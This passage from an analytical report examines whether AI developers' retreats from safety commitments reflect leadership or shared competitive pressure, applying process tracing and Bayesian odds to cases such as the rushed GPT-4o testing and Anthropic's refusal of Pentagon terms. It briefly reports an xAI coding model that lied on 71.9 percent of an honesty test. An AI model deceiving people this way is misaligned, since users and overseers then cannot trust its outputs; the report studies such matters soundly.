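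Google's leaders stayed the same, so a change of leader can't explain its revision, though a change in their beliefs could. Hassabis may sincerely have concluded that the world had become more dangerous and that democracies needed better weapons. But the events that would have persuaded him, such as the war in Ukraine and China's progress in AI, also increased the demand for military AI. Because the belief and the business opportunity arose together, their dates can't show which one led to the revision.

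The shared-cause pattern fits the four companies well. The same government was a potential customer of all of them, and each company that accepted military work made it harder for the others to justify refusing. Despite the similar timing, the companies differ greatly in what they accept. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use, whereas xAI is committed to deploying military AI "without ideological constraints", a phrase the institute quotes.

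### Why the dates can mislead

Companies decide on policies before they publish them. Suppose a board agrees in November to drop a pledge, a rival launches a strong model in January, and the company publishes the new policy in February. Anyone working from public dates will attribute the change to the launch, which came two months after the board's decision. OpenAI published a detailed account of Astra eleven days after its provisional finding, but rewriting a whole framework probably takes months. Meta published its latest framework with Muse Spark, so the date reflects the launch schedule rather than when Meta chose the wording.

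Staff often draft leaders' statements to defend a decision the company has already made, and a statement can appear before the revision to prepare the public for it. Statements from before the decision are more useful, particularly when the leader was talking to people who didn't want to hear them. Emails and board minutes would be better still.

Developers also copy each other. OpenAI acknowledges in the footnotes of its 2025 framework that its new reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Anthropic says one of its original aims was to encourage similar policies elsewhere. Loopholes can spread this way too. If four developers copied one clause, that is much weaker evidence of a common pressure than if each wrote its own. Comparing the wording may help distinguish the two cases, because copied clauses tend to share phrases,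 while developers responding separately to the same pressure are more likely to arrive at different rules. OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses differ enough to suggest that neither developer simply copied the other.

Deadlines can also make revisions coincide. Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI published or revised frameworks in February 2025, the month of the French summit that served as the deadline for the Seoul commitments. That deadline explains the timing well enough without assuming any new competitive pressure.

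Laws may also affect what the revisions contain. California's Senate Bill 53 penalises large developers for violating their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate and much thinner framework to satisfy the law, just before it took effect at the start of 2026. The more detailed policy stayed voluntary, and Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than two months later. OpenAI, which has different leaders but faces the same law, made a similar split in May (OpenAI 2026). It published a document that matches its practices to the California law and the EU's code of practice, and left the practices that go beyond the law in its older framework.

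The EU also seems to have influenced which risks the companies cover. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion (AI's ability to manipulate people's beliefs) under its main framework. Around that time, the EU's code moved from mandatory to voluntary testing for models that could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. The code may have influenced OpenAI, companies may have lobbied for the change in the code, or OpenAI and the EU may have responded to the same doubts about whether the risk was severe enough.

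### Moving together from different levels

When every developer loosens its commitments at the same time, leaders may still account for differences in how often developers breach them. Suppose competition raises breaches from one a year to three at developer A, and from four to six at developer B. The timeline explains the increase of two at each developer, but not why A has three fewer breaches a year than B both before and after. A's leader could be responsible for all of that difference or none of it.

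A shared pressure might also shrink the difference between developers. If A had gone from one breach to five while B went from four to six, the gap would have fallen from three to one, and whatever made A better would have mattered less under pressure. The AI Safety Index is a rough check for this. Developers' scores did not generally converge between December 2024 and Summer 2026, the period in which all four retreats took place. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI fell from 0.81 to 0.38, but its lead over Meta fell only from 1.48 to 1.34, and its lead over Google DeepMind grew from 0.58 to 0.65.

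Anthropic and xAI also handled inconvenient rules differently. Anthropic rewrote its policy openly and explained why. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a certain honesty test. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test, and argued that the rule didn't apply to coding models. A breach record would show a weakened policy at Anthropic and, unless xAI's reading of the rule holds up, a breach at xAI.

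Leaders might also affect how long a pledge survives. Anthropic's lasted 29 months, longer than those of OpenAI, Meta or Google DeepMind, as we would expect if worried leaders give way more slowly. But even if leaders made no difference, Anthropic's pledge would have had a one in four chance of lasting longest. Anthropic was also the first of the four to make a pledge, so more of those 29 months fell in the period when no model was close to triggering it.

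## Examining who made a decision and under what pressure

The dates of policies and statements rarely show who made a decision or what else that person could have done. In process tracing, researchers follow a single decision through documents and testimony to try to establish both, along with the reason the decision-maker gave at the time.

If a product team picked a launch date without asking the chief executive, the chief executive's beliefs explain little about the choice. If nobody suggested a later date, the launch doesn't show how the chief executive would have responded to one.

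### What the evidence has to show

Leadership and pressure can both contribute to a decision, so a researcher should define the two accounts in ways that don't overlap. Under the leadership account, another available leader would have decided differently under the same pressure, while under the incentive account, that leader would have made the same decision.

If a chief executive's judgement made the difference to a launch date, the chief executive must have known the date beforehand. Political scientists call a check for such necessary evidence a hoop test, because an explanation has to jump through the hoop to remain plausible. Chief executives know about most launches, so passing this test adds little support for the explanation, but failing it almost rules the explanation out.

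In a smoking-gun test, an investigator looks for evidence that would be surprising unless the account being tested were true. For the leadership account, an example is an email in which the chief executive refuses a two-week delay that the board, the investors and the product team had all accepted, because pressure could hardly explain the refusal. But most decisions produce no such email, even when the leader was responsible, so failing to find one barely weakens the leadership account.

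### Working out the odds

Bayes' rule gives the strength of each piece of evidence a number:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence under the leadership account ÷ chance under the incentive account)*

Suppose the leadership and incentive accounts start out equally likely, with odds of 1 to 1. Then a memo turns up that would exist 60 percent of the time under the leadership account and 20 percent of the time under the incentive account. The memo is three times as likely under the leadership account, so the odds become 3 to 1 in favor of that account, or a probability of 75 percent. A second, independent piece of evidence of equal strength raises the odds to 9 to 1, or 90 percent.

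Now suppose the second item is a newspaper article whose only source is the person who leaked the memo. Once that person had started talking to reporters, the article was about as likely under either account, so it leaves the odds near 3 to 1. Ten such articles would also leave them there, but a researcher who treated the memo and all ten articles as independent would get odds of 177,147 to 1 (3¹¹).

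The same arithmetic shows how the two tests differ.

| Invented figures | Hoop test: the chief executive knew the date beforehand | Smoking-gun test: the chief executive refused a delay that everyone else accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding this under the leadership account | 98% | 20% |
| Chance of finding this under the incentive account | 70% | 1% |
| Effect on the odds if the evidence shows it | × 1.4 | × 20 |
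| Effect on the odds if it doesn't | × 0.07 | × 0.8 |

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, warn that researchers can't specify these probabilities unambiguously in real cases. They still find the method useful when scholars disagree, because it shows where the disagreement lies. For example, two people with different final odds may disagree only about one email.

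### The release of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's developer conference. GPT-4o was the first major model to go through the testing in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which was then five months old.

Three people told the Washington Post that safety staff had felt pressure to hurry the tests to meet a date OpenAI's leaders had set. According to the story, which the Sun Journal reprinted, the testing took one week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

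Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) interviewed current and former employees for *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled*. They report that the testers had nine days and asked Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. Murati had sometimes delayed earlier launches for safety teams, over the objections of commercial teams, but she said this launch date could not move. According to their sources, OpenAI had picked it to draw attention away from Google. OpenAI denies this and says that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

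If those sources are right, the incentive account passes its hoop test, because OpenAI knew about Google's event before it fixed the date. Murati had granted extra time before but refused it this time, so something other than her general attitude to safety probably changed. It may have been Google's event or an instruction from Altman.

The *First Amended Complaint* in a lawsuit over a teenager's death alleges that Altman brought the launch forward from later in the year after learning of Google's plans, and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. A document proving this would show who decided and what the alternative was. But the complaint cites no document or named witness for the claim that Altman overruled staff, and it contains one side's allegations, not a court's findings.

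Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a second lawsuit, makes the same allegation. Both complaints repeat an anonymous quotation about the launch party that first appeared in the Post. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* also drew on the Post's story. The four documents that describe a one-week test are therefore close to one piece of evidence for calculating odds.

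The article by Kahn and colleagues is probably a partly independent source. It reports nine days where the Post reports a week, and copied accounts usually agree on numbers. But outsiders can't tell how independent it is, because some of the same anonymous employees may have spoken to both publications.

The launch date and the model were separate choices. A member of the preparedness team, which tests for severe risks, told the Post that he, Murati and other leaders had agreed on a fallback plan in April. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. He thought a week was enough for the tests, though he admitted that this was not the best way to do them. Leaders who were indifferent to the results would have had little reason to agree to the plan.

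It is unclear whether OpenAI's release of GPT-4o was a breach, so a careful record would list it as disputed. The company had promised not to release any model with a high risk rating, and it rated GPT-4o medium. Kahn and colleagues' source says testing was not entirely finished at launch, and that a researcher later found signs of high risk in the model's ability to persuade people. OpenAI attributes the higher rating to a flaw in the later tests.

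The evidence that Altman himself made the decision is stronger for the release of o1, a reasoning model, four months later. Kahn and colleagues report that he insisted on a fast launch, largely to impress investors during a funding round, although many of Murati's teams thought the model wasn't ready. Two members of the board's safety committee defended the testing as rigorous. Another chief executive trying to raise as much as $7 billion might also have insisted on a fast launch.

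Altman doesn't always put the launch first, either. OpenAI delayed the release of Astra in August 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), though it was under pressure to be cautious after the Hugging Face break-in. The three releases are more consistent with a leader who responds to circumstances than with one who always rushes. They don't show whether another leader would have responded differently.

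### Who had the power to stop a release

Researchers can use formal decision rights to identify whose emails to look for. When OpenAI released GPT-4o, its Safety Advisory Group received a scorecard of the risks and advised the company's leaders. The preparedness team had warned the group that it would have little time to analyse the results. As of mid-2026, OpenAI's leaders could still override the group, according to the Future of Life Institute.

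This power to override makes OpenAI's leaders responsible for a release even if the group approved it. An override would be excellent evidence, because it would show both the alternative and who rejected it. A lack of overrides would be much weaker evidence of good leadership, because advisers who expect to be overruled may not object. According to Stan, the safety teams have reported to Mia Glaese since the July 2026 reorganisation, so some objections may never reach Altman.

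Murati described something close to an override in sworn testimony in 2026. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she said Altman had once wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board. Competition more easily explains why a leader would want to skip a review than why a leader would mislead a colleague about it. If Altman knew the claim was false, this is stronger evidence of a leadership effect than anything known about GPT-4o. But Altman may have made an honest mistake, and Murati is not a neutral witness because she now runs another AI company.

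At Google DeepMind, it is unclear who besides the executives can halt a deployment. If the company released a model despite an internal warning, outsiders would not know whether Hassabis, Pichai or a committee had rejected the warning, or whether any of them had received it. At xAI, the institute found no procedure connecting a breach of a danger threshold to the decision to release a model, so a model could cross a threshold without anyone formally deciding to accept the risk.

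### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted to keep two exclusions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The exclusions were narrow. Amodei said Anthropic accepted about 98 to 99 percent of uses, according to PPC Land. A Pentagon spokesperson said the department had no interest in either excluded use, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*.

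On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until that Friday to agree. Officials threatened to cancel the contract, and also to label the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, according to PBS News. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, the day before the deadline. The contract, which Anthropic later lost, was worth $200 million, according to Reuters' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* (2026).

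This decision is easier to trace than the release of GPT-4o. Amodei announced it in his own name and gave his reasons before anyone knew the outcome. The Pentagon had also publicly stated the alternative. The public record does not include the internal debate, however. If the board and the other founders all favoured refusing, Amodei's personal contribution may have been small.

Other developers' responses are the best evidence that the pressure alone did not determine the answer. A government official said that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all been more willing to work with the Pentagon, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026). All four companies dealt with the same customer in the same months. To explain the difference by incentives alone, a researcher would need to find a weaker pressure or a larger reward at Anthropic.

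But this doesn't separate Amodei's effect from the effects of Anthropic's staff, corporate form and other founders. As with the choice of corporate form, his leadership effect could be zero if the alternative leader were a co-founder and large if it were an outsider, such as an executive from a defence contractor.

On the day of the ultimatum, Anthropic also published the policy that ended its pause pledge. Amodei therefore gave up one commitment and defended another within three days. Neither a tendency to keep his word nor a tendency to give in to pressure explains both decisions. He may have cared more about the military limits, or keeping them may have harmed Anthropic less than a pause would have.

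### Why costly acts tell more than statements

Almost any chief executive will say that safety matters, but fewer will give up money for it. The table compares leaders who care about a limit on their products with leaders who don't.

| Invented figures | Leader who cares | Leader who doesn't | Odds, starting from 1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the limit matters | 90% | 80% | 1.1 to 1 |
| Refuses to drop it, at a loss | 60% | 10% | 6 to 1 |
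| Refuses to drop it, at a profit | 80% | 60% | 1.3 to 1 |

A refusal is strong evidence of a leadership effect only if the leader expected it to harm the company overall. Anthropic's refusal may not meet this condition, because the company may have expected to gain more than it lost. Engineers who worry about military AI might prefer to work there, and customers might trust a company that keeps its limits under threat.

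The $200 million contract was small for Anthropic, about 0.3 percent of the $65 billion the company raised three months later. The Associated Press (2026) wrote at the time that Anthropic could afford to lose a defence contract. If losing the contract were the whole cost, a modest gain in reputation could have made up for it.

The financial cost of the threatened label was much harder to estimate. As far as Anthropic knew, the government had never applied it to an American company. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Amodei indicated he was prepared for both the label and the loss of hundreds of millions of dollars in federal contracts. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the government then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it. That could have driven away some of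 the business customers Anthropic depends on.

Courts have since disagreed about the label. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a judge in California found in August that it was unlawful retaliation, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. In September a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026). Neither ruling changes what we can infer about Amodei from the refusal, which depends on the consequences he expected in February. If Anthropic's lawyers had told him that the label would quickly fail in court, the refusal was less of a sacrifice than it looked.

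Anthropic's internal forecasts from that month would be the best test of the reputation argument. Without them, researchers could check whether job applications and sales rose sharply just after the refusal, compared with earlier trends and with rivals. Anthropic's later profits and stock-market listing can't show whether the argument is right, because a better product would explain them equally well.

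The rivals' behaviour counts somewhat against the argument. If refusing was good business for any AI company, OpenAI, Google and xAI could have profited from it too. Plausibly, it was good business only for a company already known for caution. But Anthropic's leaders spent years building that reputation, so its effect on the decision is partly an effect of their leadership and not purely of incentives.

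The refusal is still the strongest evidence of a leadership effect among these decisions, because the threatened consequences were serious and other developers responded differently. It does not show that Anthropic is generally reluctant to do military work. The institute's reviewers criticised some of its military engagements. When interviewers asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used Claude, but maintained that the use stayed within Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision.

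### Which decisions leave a record

Much of the evidence about OpenAI comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit over its change from a nonprofit. The trial gave outsiders a rare view of the company, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Material from one lawsuit can also be used in others. A judge in separate litigation ordered OpenAI to hand over Greg Brockman's journal, which had come to light in Musk's case, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reports. Copyright plaintiffs also obtained an order for the depositions of Altman, Brockman and Satya Nadella, according to MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions* (2026). A developer that has not faced such lawsuits may have made similar decisions that outsiders cannot trace.

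Lawsuits also affect what kind of evidence becomes public. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used testimony from former colleagues to attack Altman's credibility. The lawyers had good reason to look for evidence about Altman's character, but little reason to show that any other chief executive would have done the same. The claim concerned a charitable trust, and NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* reports that the judge said the trial was not about AI's safety risks. The judge dismissed the case after the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the testimony about Altman never led to a ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

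Court testimony can still improve on a leak. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that Microsoft's unapproved trial of GPT-4 first surfaced when a former OpenAI researcher said some employees believed it had happened, and that Microsoft denied it at the time. In 2026 Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified that the model had gone live in India through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). Her testimony gave researchers a named witness and a place to check.

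Leaks have their own bias. Kahn and colleagues' sources asked for anonymity because they feared breaking nondisclosure agreements. Employees angry about a decision are probably more willing to take that risk than those who think it was reasonable.

Giving in to pressure also tends to leave more evidence than resisting it. Suppose a leader gives in on five of ten hard decisions and resists on the other five. Reporters and lawyers uncover four of the five times the leader gave in but only one of the five refusals, because quietly delaying a launch by a month rarely leads to a lawsuit or an angry resignation. The visible record then shows the leader giving in 80 percent of the time, when the true figure is 50 percent. Anthropic's refusal escaped this bias because the Pentagon made its demand in public. In other cases, it helps to start from a full list of major launches, as with the breach record,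 and to keep launches on the list even when the decisions behind them can't be traced.
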